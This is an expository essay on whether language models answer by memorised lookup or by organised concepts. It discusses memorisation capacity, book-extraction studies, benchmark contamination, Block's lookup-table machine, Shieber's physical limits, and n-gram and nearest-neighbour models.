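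The method stops working when the training data covers every possible string. If the data had contained all 2,000,000 strings, a list of them would also need log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits per string, the same as the grammar, and there would be no held-out strings to test. The list would have no unintended memorisation by Morris and colleagues' definition, although it works purely by lookup. Their measure concerns how much information a system has about its data, and the same information can be stored as a list or as a rule. To tell the two apart in this case, researchers would have to look inside the system or teach it a new word, as Evans proposed.

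### How much a network can store

Morris and colleagues also wanted to measure the most a network could memorise. They needed data with no general pattern, so they generated random strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token with equal probability from a set of 2,048. Since log₂ 2,048 = 11, each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. No token helps to predict another, so if a trained network can encode the strings in fewer bits, the whole saving comes from memorisation.

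They trained small GPT-type networks, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on increasingly large sets of these strings. Each network memorised small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total number of bits it held levelled off. This limit was roughly proportional to the network's size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a network with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 strings.

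Those networks used 16 bits for each parameter. Doubling this to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the networks did not use most of the extra bits to store data. The measured capacity is a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier, lower estimate of about 2 bits per parameter.

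Capacity limits how much a network can memorise, but it does not show how much of that capacity a network trained on ordinary text uses. Morris and colleagues suggest that networks begin to generalise when their capacity is full, but Wang and colleagues dispute this. If the limit holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens. It would have about one bit of capacity for every 500 tokens, which is too little to memorise most of its training data word for word.

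Morris and colleagues also ran extraction tests on carefully deduplicated web text. With enough training data, their models completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen. They conclude that all the successful extractions from these large datasets were due to generalisation, and more broadly that generating a text does not prove memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that the "unseen" passages may have had near-copies in the training data, and that a negative result for one procedure doesn't apply to others. Both groups agree that a match means little without a comparison. Morris and colleagues' result is about the average passage in deduplicated data, whereas real training data contain some texts many times.

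### Whole books

The clearest evidence that large models store long passages comes from books. In a 2025 study, Cooper, Lemley and others tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books.

Llama 3.1 70B, another Meta model, was an exception for some titles. It had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages chosen at random from the whole collection. But about 91 per cent of the first Harry Potter book was in passages that the model had at least a 1 per cent chance of reproducing exactly, compared with 0.4 per cent of a less famous novel, *Sandman Slim*. When the researchers started it with only "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line of the Harry Potter book, and supplied the chapter headings as it went along, it wrote a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

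Predictability can't explain this result. In the same measurements on books published after the model's training, no passage came near the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places.

This is also consistent with the capacity result. *The Great Gatsby* has about 270,000 characters, or about 2.2 million bits uncompressed at 8 bits per character. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 250 billion bits, so the novel would take up less than a hundred-thousandth of its capacity. A model can therefore have room for many entire books and still be far too small to store most of its training data.

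A language model can memorise much more text than a user is ever likely to see. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author and concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of the older book. The model assigned much of this text such a low probability that it would practically never output it. Even with 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could expect to get only about 12 per cent of the book word for word.

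Commercial chatbots can also recite books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting books from production language models* that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 per cent of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word when simply asked to continue it. Most of the study's experiments on books yielded 10 per cent or less of the text.

These results make it risky to infer the success premise from a fluent, correct answer alone, especially when the question is popular. But they are not evidence that models answer most questions by recitation.

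### Leaked test questions

As with SWE-bench, a high score is weak evidence for the success premise if the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. If 40 of a test's 100 questions have leaked, a model that recites those 40 answers and can solve 30 per cent of the others will score 58, nearly twice the 30 it would have scored on 100 new questions.

Developers therefore search their training data for text that also appears in the test. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-4's developers looked for shared runs of 50 characters, and Llama 3's looked for shared runs of eight tokens. The deletion experiments showed that such searches can miss near-copies, and outsiders usually can't search the data.

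Another method is to alter the questions slightly. A model that has memorised an item should fail abruptly when the wording changes, while one that has learned the skill should get worse gradually. In *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), Djiré, Barr and colleagues applied this method to eight models that write or analyse code, using 19 sets of problems. They made small changes that a person would ignore, increased them in steps and recorded the largest drop in performance from one step to the next.

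StarCoder, one of the eight models, had drops of up to 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems from its training data. The signs of memorisation were much weaker for two sets that researchers had often suspected of leaking into training data. Scores were between 0.2 and 0.4 for Defects4J, a collection of software bugs, and below 0.1 for CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws. Djiré and colleagues take this to suggest that the models may be generalising on those problems.

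That is plausible, but the method is less reliable than comparing texts known to be in the training data with texts known not to be. As Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, a model can also fail on altered questions because it knew little about the subject. A model that stores an item might still recognise it after a small change, as Yetman's translator recognised "kitty" by its resemblance to "kitten". A low score would then reflect approximate retrieval.

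### Stored parts in new answers

Memorisation and generalisation can also contribute to the same answer. Liu and colleagues showed a simple form of this by further training models on copies of a text they had never seen, with random tokens replacing real ones at different places in each copy. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random. No copy contained the passage it produced, so the model must have combined what it had learned from many of them. The models mostly failed when each copy instead contained only a short unbroken stretch of the text, surrounded by random tokens.

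*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a similar idea called "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces together a text from overlapping or similar sequences in its training data.

In these cases the result is still an existing text, but a person or model can also combine stored parts into an answer that appears in no existing text. Someone who works out 47 × 6 on paper recalls that 7 × 6 is 42 and 4 × 6 is 24, then uses a procedure to combine them. They may never have seen the answer, 282, before. A language model could similarly work out which river runs through the birthplace of the author of *Frankenstein* by combining separate facts about Mary Shelley and London.

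The measures described above don't clearly separate memorisation from generalisation for widely repeated facts. Thousands of texts mention that London is on the Thames, so removing one of them from the training data barely changes a model's predictions, and a good reference model would also predict the fact. Both counterfactual memorisation and the bit count would therefore classify it as general knowledge, even though the model has to learn it as a separate item.

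Whether the organisation premise holds depends on how a system combines the items it has stored. Long multiplication works for any digits because it treats each digit as a separate part with its own role. A system that joins fragments because their wording overlaps has no such procedure, so it will succeed only where it has stored suitable fragments.

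## Whether every answer could be stored in advance

The best-known machine that converses purely by lookup comes from Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block designed it to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person or a machine.

Block starts with every string of sentences that people could type, one after another, in an hour. This set is enormous but finite, because English has a limited number of words and people type at a limited speed. Some of these strings are conversations in which at least one party always replies sensibly. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing all of these conversations, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point.

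When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A tidier version stores a tree, with one reply for each thing the judge might say at each point. Either version would reply sensibly to anything for an hour. Block thinks it would still have "the intelligence of a toaster", because it would show only the programmers' intelligence.

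The programmers could prepare for a test of any fixed length, but no finite table covers conversations of unlimited length. Block replies that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a Turing test lasting 500 years. One could respond that a person with unlimited memory who never died could continue for ever. Block accepts that this may be true, but says it is a claim about a person's internal mechanisms, and a behavioural test was supposed to avoid relying on such claims.

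A language model has a finite number of possible inputs because it can only read a limited amount of text at once. GPT-3, for example, reads up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it has 50,257^2,048 possible inputs of the maximum length, or about 10^9,628. People sometimes defend the storage premise by saying that there are infinitely many possible questions, which is true of English but not of the inputs a model can read. People defending the storage premise therefore have to argue that the table would be too big to build.

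### How big the table would be

Block considers this objection and roughly estimates the number of possible conversations. There are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and Block assumes that 10^15 of them make sense, admitting that this figure is arbitrary. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, so there would be (10^15)^100 = 10^1,500 possible conversations.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gets a much larger number by counting the messages the judge might type. If each message has at most 500 characters and consists mostly of common words, there are about 10^367 possible messages. With about 50 exchanges in an hour, the tree would have more than 10^17,000 branching points. Both this number and the smaller estimate are far too large for every answer to be stored, since the observable universe contains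 only about 10^80 atoms.

Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) uses arithmetic instead of conversation, because a sensible conversation is hard to define exactly. A person who can't add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. The room contains Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on, and finds the correct total written at the end without having to add.

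However, Book A would need (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries, too many to fit in the universe, even though each question fits on one page and each answer has at most 12 digits. Levesque contrasts Book A with Book B, a pamphlet that contains a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and instructions for adding columns and carrying digits. He thinks someone who memorised Book B would have learned to add, even if they never realised that the symbols stood for numbers.

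Book B also contains a lookup table, so a system can use one and still count as adding. Levesque goes further with Book C, which stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers and explains how to use them to add longer lists. This method amounts to ordinary column addition with ten billion possible values for each "digit". If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the same table would give the answer in one step, and Levesque would not call that adding.

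### The limits of physics

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) calculated that a memorising machine using all the storage in the universe could sustain a conversation for less than a minute. Shieber (2014) refined the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*.

Written English carries roughly one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. At 200 words a minute, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second, so there are about 2^(16.7t) different conversations lasting t seconds. A machine that needs at least one bit of storage for each of them can therefore last no longer than

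t = log₂(storage in bits) / 16.7

Shieber generously assumes that the machine is as large as the observable universe, whose size he estimates from its age. The machine stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres across, so it holds about 5 × 10^183 bits. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 610, and dividing by 16.7 gives 36.6 seconds.

The result depends little on the assumptions, because making the storage ten times larger adds only 0.2 seconds of conversation. One could object that Block's tree needs only one reply to each thing the judge says, so only the judge's words multiply the number of branches. If the machine did half the talking, the conversation could last about twice as long, but it would still be very short.

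A machine the size of the universe would also be too slow, because signals from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. Allowing for this delay reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. With a more ordinary storage density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a sphere with a radius of one mile would reach its limit after 5.6 seconds.

### Block's reply

Block answers the objection about size by saying that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. A definition is supposed to hold in every conceivable case, so one conceivable exception refutes it, even if nobody could build the machine.

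I think this reply succeeds against that target. It also shows that a system that answers well without concepts is conceivable, but not that one could be built.

Block suggests that the machine might still be physically possible. If matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible, a table of any size could fit into a volume no larger than a human head. Shieber replies that this conflicts with the holographic principle, a result from research on quantum gravity that limits the information in a region according to its surface area, however finely its matter can be divided. This limit reduces the 36.6 seconds to 24.5.

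Block also suggests making the table smaller. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or combine a modest set of stored conversations with tricks for changing the subject. McDermott objects that a machine with shortcuts no longer works by lookup alone, so Block's claims about the full table may not apply to it.

For example, suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. A full table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A programmer could replace these branches with one by having the machine save the name and insert it wherever a reply needs it. The saved name is then a simple variable that the machine reuses in many different replies, which is part of what it means to have organised concepts. Other shortcuts, such as giving a stock reply to a keyword, save space without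 creating a reusable variable.

### McDermott's criticism

McDermott also doubts that the full table would be unintelligent. Suppose a computer program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. It keeps a record of her beliefs, updates the record after each message and uses it to work out her reply. The test lasts an hour and each message has a finite number of possibilities, so another program could compute all her replies in advance. It would start with her reply to every possible first message, then her reply to every possible second message after each of those, and so on until the hour was up. Once it had stored all the replies, the record of her beliefs would no longer be needed, and deleting it would leave Block's table.

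Programmers use similar transformations to make software faster, and each step leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. McDermott sees no plausible step at which the program would stop being intelligent, and concludes that if the original program had mental states, the table has them too.

This argument isn't conclusive, because a series of small steps can remove a property even if no single step clearly does so. Removing grains of sand one at a time eventually leaves no heap. Even if McDermott is right about the table's intelligence, the table might still lack organised concepts. The original program stores the name of Aunt Bertha's husband, Herb, in one place and uses it in every reply that mentions him, so changing that record would change all those replies. In the finished table, "Herb" appears separately in a vast number of entries, and changing one entry changes only one reply. The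 transformation has removed the kind of reuse that the organisation premise is about.

McDermott's construction also raises the question of where a table's good answers come from. If a team of people wrote them, McDermott thinks the table only relays their thoughts after a delay. If the table came from a model of a mind, organised concepts may have produced every entry even though the table doesn't contain them. Similarly, people with concepts wrote most of a language model's training data, but this doesn't settle whether the model itself has any concepts.

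### What a test can rule out

No finite set of correct answers proves that a system isn't using a lookup table, because a table containing exactly those answers would also have passed. A tester can get much stronger evidence by choosing questions at random from a large set.

Suppose a machine has stored the sums of 10^13 pairs of ten-digit numbers, which would take about 40 terabytes for the answers alone. There are 10^20 possible pairs, so the machine has stored the answer to a randomly chosen one with probability

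10^13 / 10^20 = 10^−7

or one in ten million. The chance of having stored both of two random pairs is about one in 10^14. A handful of correct answers is therefore excellent evidence that the machine is doing something other than retrieving stored sums.

Shieber (2007) applies similar reasoning to conversation, comparing a test's questions to darts thrown at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, probably more than half the board is red. Similarly, a system that can answer at most half of all possible questions has a probability of less than e^(−k/16) of answering at least 75 per cent of k random questions correctly. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A tester can therefore infer from a sample that the system could also answer a large share of the unasked questions. Storing answers to a large share of all possible conversations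 takes far more space than storing answers to the sample, and the physical limit applies to this larger amount.

This reasoning requires the tester to choose the questions at random and keep them secret. Shieber points out that a transcript proves much less to someone who only reads it, because the questions could have been chosen to suit the machine.

Users don't choose questions at random. They ask how to boil an egg far more often than they ask for the sum of two particular ten-digit numbers. A table of stored answers could therefore fail a test of randomly chosen questions and still answer many of the questions people ask.

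Repetition helps a table less in long conversations, because a good reply often depends on what came before. Suppose, optimistically, that the table had a suitable reply to 90 per cent of messages at every stage. If the chance of having a reply were independent for each message, the table would cover all the messages in a 20-message conversation only about 12 per cent of the time.

### The smallest possible table

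Testers can also rule out a table if they know how much space the system has and can show that even the most compressed table would not fit.

Suppose a table has m entries in total, and that entry i appears nᵢ times. To save space, the table can replace each entry with a code made of bits, using shorter codes for more common entries. If the machine is to tell where each code ends, the code lengths lᵢ have to satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

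Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1

This says, in effect, that there are only so many short codes to go round. The total length of the table is Σ nᵢlᵢ. Minimising that total under the inequality gives

lᵢ = log₂(m / nᵢ)

An entry that makes up a quarter of the table therefore gets a code of 2 bits, and one that makes up a thousandth gets about 10. Putting these lengths into the total gives

minimum size = Σ nᵢ log₂(m / nᵢ) = m × H

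where H is the entropy of the entries, or their average surprise. In other words, the minimum size is the number of entries times their entropy. A real table would be somewhat bigger, because codes have a whole number of bits and the machine also needs a program to decode them.

There are 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. If the table lists them in a fixed order, the machine can find each sum by its position, so the table only has to store the answers. There are 199 possible answers, but some are much more common than others. The answer 99 appears 100 times, while 0 appears only once. The entropy is about 7.4 bits per answer, so the table needs at least 74,000 bits, or about 9 kilobytes. A shorter program that gets all 10,000 sums right can't be a list that codes each answer separately.

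Each sum in a row is one more than the sum before it. A table compressed using this pattern could be much smaller than 74,000 bits, but only because it would contain part of the rule for addition.

Ruling out a table does not show what the system does instead. Levesque argues that any method of adding long lists without looking up the whole answer must take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and that doing so is addition. That is plausible for sums, where every digit has to be right. Levesque also says that conversation in Chinese is so much more complex than addition that it would be ludicrous to expect a trick to work there. This step is weaker, because a conversation usually allows many acceptable replies, and a vague one may be enough.

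### How much a trained model could store

How much a neural network can store depends on how many weights it has and how much each one can hold. Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per weight, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 when its networks had to learn random labels. The amount per weight evidently depends on the network, the task and the training.

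Such measurements give only lower bounds. A firm upper limit is the number of bits needed to write the network down. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) explains that this is roughly the number of weights times the bits used for each. A network that uses 16 bits per weight therefore can't hold more than 16 bits of information per weight.

Kimi K2, an open model released by the Chinese company Moonshot in 2025, has about a trillion weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At Shieber's five bits per word, its training text contains about 57 trillion bits. At the rate Morris and colleagues measured, the model could store about 3.6 trillion bits, or 6 per cent of the total. At the limit of 16 bits per weight, it could store about 16 trillion. Repeated texts would reduce the 57 trillion, since the model would need to store them only once. Even so, the model probably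 can't hold a complete copy of its training text, let alone answers to every question someone might ask about it.

The gap is much larger for arithmetic. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 3.4 × 10^21 bits, some 200 million times as many as a network with a trillion 16-bit weights could hold. If such a network reliably adds random ten-digit numbers without outside tools, it isn't looking up the answers in a complete table.

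Storing single facts is more feasible. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a very large public database. Models have already reached that size. Many of these facts, such as a person's date of birth, also can't be worked out from a general rule.

Combining facts greatly increases the number of answers to store. Suppose a model can give the dates of birth of 100 million people. There are about 5 × 10^15 pairs of people, and at one bit per answer, storing which member of each pair is older would take at least 300 times as much space as a trillion 16-bit weights provide. The model can instead store the 100 million dates and compare two of them when somebody asks. The storage premise is therefore false for the individual facts but true for a separate list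 of answers about pairs.

### When training covers every question

So far the table has been too big to store, or has had gaps. The storage premise doesn't help if training includes every query the system will meet and the system has room for all the answers. Coverage of the queries and capacity for the answers can vary independently, so there are four cases.

| | Enough capacity to store all the training answers | Too little capacity |
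|---|---|---|
| **Complete coverage** | Stored answers are enough for a perfect score, so good performance forces nothing more | A full list doesn't fit, so a perfect score requires the system to exploit patterns in the answers |
| **Incomplete coverage** | The system can store its whole training set, but answering new queries reliably takes more than exact lookup | The system has to exploit patterns to do well in training, and go beyond exact lookup to answer new queries |

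Large language models are in the bottom right-hand case for text as a whole, but can be in a different case for a particular subject. None of the four cases requires a system to have organised concepts. A system might exploit a pattern just by grouping similar answers together, and a new query might resemble an old one closely enough for approximate lookup to work.

Lack of capacity doesn't guarantee that a network will find a pattern either. If the numbers in a telephone directory are random, there is no pattern to find, and a network too small to memorise them all will get some wrong.

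The number of weights needed to store a table is also uncertain. The table of 10,000 sums needs 74,000 bits, so a network with fewer than about 4,600 16-bit weights can't hold it. At 3.6 bits per weight it would need about 20,000 weights, and at 0.8 bits more than 90,000. A network with 50,000 weights might therefore have enough room, depending on which measurement applies to it. Even if it does, training may not produce a table, because that also depends on how networks learn.

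### A complete table for part of chess

Chess programs already use complete tables for the end of the game. The Syzygy tables give the result with perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, unless castling is still possible. They cover more than 400 trillion positions in less than 20 terabytes, which is less than half a bit per position. They can be this small because the results are often predictable and so can be compressed.

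For any position the tables cover, a program can look up whether it is winning without any concept of an attack or a weak pawn. The stored answers are perfect, in a domain that most people would find difficult. But programmers generated the entries with software that starts from finished games and works backwards through the rules, so the table came from a compact procedure, much as in McDermott's argument. The approach also doesn't extend to the whole game, because each additional piece multiplies the number of positions.

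### Why a perfect score stops being informative

A system trained on every possible question can't be tested on unseen ones. Researchers could train a second network on only some of the 10,000 sums and test it on the rest, but a good result would be evidence about the second network. The first network saw all 10,000 sums, so it could answer them without generalising and might have learned something different.

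Researchers can look inside the first network, teach it a new symbol, or compare its size with that of the smallest table that could store every answer. The size comparison only helps if the network is small, because a network with plenty of room could be using either a table or a procedure.

### Seeing a context once

A table that lists every sum with its answer is enough for arithmetic because each sum has only one right answer, but in ordinary text the same words can be followed by several different continuations.

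The phrase "Thanks for all the" might be followed by "fish" 80 per cent of the time and by "help" otherwise. A table built from one occurrence of the phrase stores only one of these continuations. The next time the phrase appears, there is a 32 per cent chance that the other word will follow. If the table gave that word a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite.

The table can do better by counting, but it needs many examples. After 64 occurrences, its estimate of the 80 per cent would still typically be off by about 5 percentage points. A system that also learned from similar phrases, such as "Thanks for all of the", could get a good estimate much sooner. Generalising can therefore help even when every context has appeared in training. This advantage disappears only when each context has appeared often enough for its own counts to be reliable.

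### Short phrases and whole questions

People can also easily overestimate how much a large body of text covers. With GPT-3's vocabulary there are about 2.5 billion possible sequences of two tokens, and a training set of 15 trillion tokens could easily include all of them. There are about 127 trillion possible sequences of three tokens, so the same training set could include at most 12 per cent. Most of the missing ones are gibberish, and the text might still contain nearly every three-token phrase anyone would want to use. But a normal question is about 20 tokens long, and there are about 10^94 possible sequences of that length, so the training set could include only a tiny fraction of them.

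Every short phrase in a question could be common in the training data even if the question itself never appeared there. For example, the answer to "Tom is older than Ann, and Ann is older than Raj. Who is the youngest?" is Raj, but if Tom and Raj swap places, it is Tom, and both versions could be new to a system that has stored all their phrases. The system would still need some way to use the arrangement of the phrases, and a set of shallow rules might be enough for many questions.

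## Whether new queries can be answered without concepts

A system that has seen every phrase in a question, but never the question itself, can't look up the answer and has to construct one. According to the organisation premise, a system can do this over a wide range of questions only if it has organised concepts. Sceptics can point to several simpler mechanisms that also produce text nobody has written before.

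### Counting short sequences

The oldest of these mechanisms counts words. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from the n − 1 words before it:

P(next word | last n − 1 words) = count(those words, then the next word) / count(those words)

A model that predicts each word from only the previous one can give a nonzero probability to a sentence that isn't in its corpus. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, uses a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". Two of the three sentences begin with "I", so "I" has a probability of 2/3 at the start. "I" occurs three times and is followed by "am" twice, which also gives 2/3. "Am" occurs twice and ends the sentence once, which gives 1/2. The model therefore gives the new sentence "I am" a probability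 of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/9.

| Sentence | In the corpus? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| I do not like green eggs and ham | Yes | 2/9 |
| I am Sam | Yes | 1/9 |
| Sam I am | Yes | 1/18 |
| I am | No | 2/9 |
| Sam | No | 1/6 |

The three sentences in the corpus have a combined probability of 7/18, so about 61 per cent of the sentences this model generates will be new. Many of them are silly, such as "Sam I am Sam I am". Jurafsky and Martin quote a sample from a model that counted three-word sequences in Jane Austen. In the sample, a man speaks "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed".

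Using a longer history makes the text more coherent, but longer histories are rarer, and many never appear in the training data followed by the word required. The usual remedy is to fall back to a shorter history. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) uses a simple version from 2007 called "stupid backoff". If a word has followed the full history in the training data, its score is the ratio of counts above. If not, the model drops the earliest word of the history and multiplies the word's score given the shorter history by 0.4.

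Suppose the model looks back two words and has just written "Sam I". Only "am" has ever come next, so "am" scores 1. "Do" has never followed "Sam I", but it followed "I" in one case out of three, so it scores 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.13. After that, every step of "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham" has a precedent. The model can therefore produce a sensible sentence that appears nowhere in its corpus. (These scores don't add up to 1, so they are not strictly probabilities.)

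Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed the limit on how long a sequence an n-gram model can match. Their model finds the longest sequence of tokens at the end of the text so far that also occurs in its corpus, then checks which tokens followed it there. It searched 360 billion tokens, after the researchers removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test. On text written by people, it gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for a model limited to 5-grams. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, the figure was above 75 per cent.

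Matching strings is enough to predict nearly half the tokens in ordinary text, so a good average score on next-token prediction is weak evidence of concepts. But the string-matching model did best at finishing long words, stock phrases and names that had already begun. It was not very good at recalling facts, such as which name should come next, and answers to questions depend heavily on tokens that require such recall.

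It is also easy to find questions that can't be answered from a short history. In the question about Tom, Ann and Raj, a model that looks back four words has only "Who is the youngest" to work from, so it gives the same answer when Tom and Raj swap places, and at least one of those answers is wrong. Giving the last name mentioned is right both times, but fails on "Ann is older than Raj, and Tom is older than Ann", where the last name is Ann and the youngest person is still Raj. An n-gram table can't express this last-name rule in general, because it needs separate entries for every name.

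### Finding similar contexts

An n-gram model treats two contexts as alike only if they end in the same words. "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" end differently, yet the same titles can follow both.

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a system that can use such similarities. They ran a trained network over its training text and stored two things for each token: the token, and 1,024 numbers from the network's internal state just before it. When the system reads a new context, it computes the same kind of state, finds the stored states nearest to it and predicts from the tokens that came next. Closer neighbours count for more:

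weight of a neighbour = e^(−squared distance)

For example, suppose the system finds three neighbours for "Dickens is the author of". Two are at a squared distance of 1 and came before "Oliver", and one is at a squared distance of 3 and came before "Emma". Their weights are about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.05, so "Oliver" gets 94 per cent of the total. The system then averages this result with the network's own prediction.

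On Wikipedia text, adding the neighbours lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits, so the loss fell by about 0.21 bits per word. In another test, a network trained on 100 million tokens that could search a store of 3 billion predicted better than a network trained on all 3 billion. The neighbours helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

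The system predicts new text by retrieving old text, but it relies on a measure of similarity that came from a network trained to predict text. Most of the benefit came from this measure, since perplexity improved by only 0.2 points when Khandelwal and colleagues added an ordinary n-gram model instead of the neighbours. The retrieval step may need no concepts, which would support the sceptic, but the network might have needed something like them to place "Dickens wrote" near "Dickens is the author of".

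Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes what language models do as approximate retrieval. He argues that a model reconstructs a likely completion word by word, whereas a database finds a record and returns it exactly. On his account, this explains both why models produce new text and why they can't be relied on to reproduce old text exactly.

Kambhampati's main evidence comes from planning. In Blocksworld, a classic test, the system has to find a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30 per cent of the problems, but its success rate collapsed when the researchers gave the objects and moves misleading names. The new names didn't change the logic of the problems, and conventional planning software doesn't depend on them. This suggests that GPT-4 relied on the problems' resemblance to familiar text.

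In 2024 Kambhampati's own group found that a later model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did better, solving nearly all the ordinary problems and about half of the renamed ones. Because o1-preview was also trained with extensive reinforcement learning, its success is poor evidence about what prediction alone can achieve, but it does show that failure on renamed problems was not a permanent limit of systems built on language models.

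### How closely word counts match transformers

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, neural networks that can use any part of their input. If n-gram statistics could reproduce their predictions, the sceptic's case would be much stronger.

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested this with a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories. Nguyen built 378 rules from the last seven tokens of context. Each rule keeps some tokens, ignores others and lets others stand for any token. After "the tired dog", a rule might count what follows "the", then any word, then "dog". For 79 per cent of predictions, the best-fitting rule and the transformer had the same most likely next token. With another transformer on Wikipedia text, the figure was 68 per cent.

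But Nguyen chose the best rule for each context after seeing the transformer's prediction. With hundreds of rules to choose from, we should expect some agreement, and the method can't identify in advance which rule will fit. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation. Much of the transformer's predictive ability could depend on whatever selects the right rule for each context.

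In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used a fixed formula to predict the log-probability that language models gave to words in sentences that were not in the training data. The formula combined three quantities: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. They applied it to more than 1,400 snapshots taken during the training of models with up to 12 billion parameters. At a peak early in training, the formula explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation in log-probability. The figure then fell, but never below half.

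The fit fell most for the largest models, which were also starting to outperform the smaller ones on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models were using more complex cues. Their results may not hold for today's much larger models, but the trend counts against the idea that bigger models are just better n-gram models.

A correlation between a model's predictions and n-gram counts also doesn't show that the model works by using such counts, because they record real regularities in text and any good predictor will partly agree with them. After "She was born", a person who understands biographies will expect "in", and a table of word counts will also give it a high probability. Stronger evidence would come from inside the network, and Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found small sets of weights in transformers that predict from the previous token alone.

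Word counts are still useful to modern networks. Magnusson and colleagues added tables of sequences of up to six tokens to transformers with up to a billion parameters. Ordinary transformers would have needed 46–89 per cent more computation to match the improvement in prediction. To match the improvement on a range of tasks, including science, code and mathematics, they would have needed 6–56 per cent more. The tables evidently help a network predict text more than they help it give the right answers.

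### Producing valid text without knowing the language

A theorem gives the sceptic a different kind of support. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a game in which a "language" is any infinite set of strings. The learner has a countable list of candidate languages, meaning that the list may be infinite but its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An opponent secretly picks one language from the list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner must produce a string of its own, and it is never told whether it was right. The learner wins if, after some finite number of steps, every string it produces is both new and in the secret language.

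Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one method works for every countable list of infinite languages. Given examples from an unknown language on the list, the method eventually produces only new strings that belong to that language. This is surprising because Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 had shown that identifying the language from such examples is often impossible, however many are given.

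Suppose, for example, that the candidate sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the opponent reveals 12. The secret set could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. The learner doesn't need to know which, because 24, 36 and every other multiple of 12 belong to all six.

Identification is possible in this example. The learner can always guess the multiples of the largest number that divides everything revealed so far. If the opponent reveals 12 and then 8, the guess becomes the multiples of 4. The guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct, although the learner can't be certain when that has happened.

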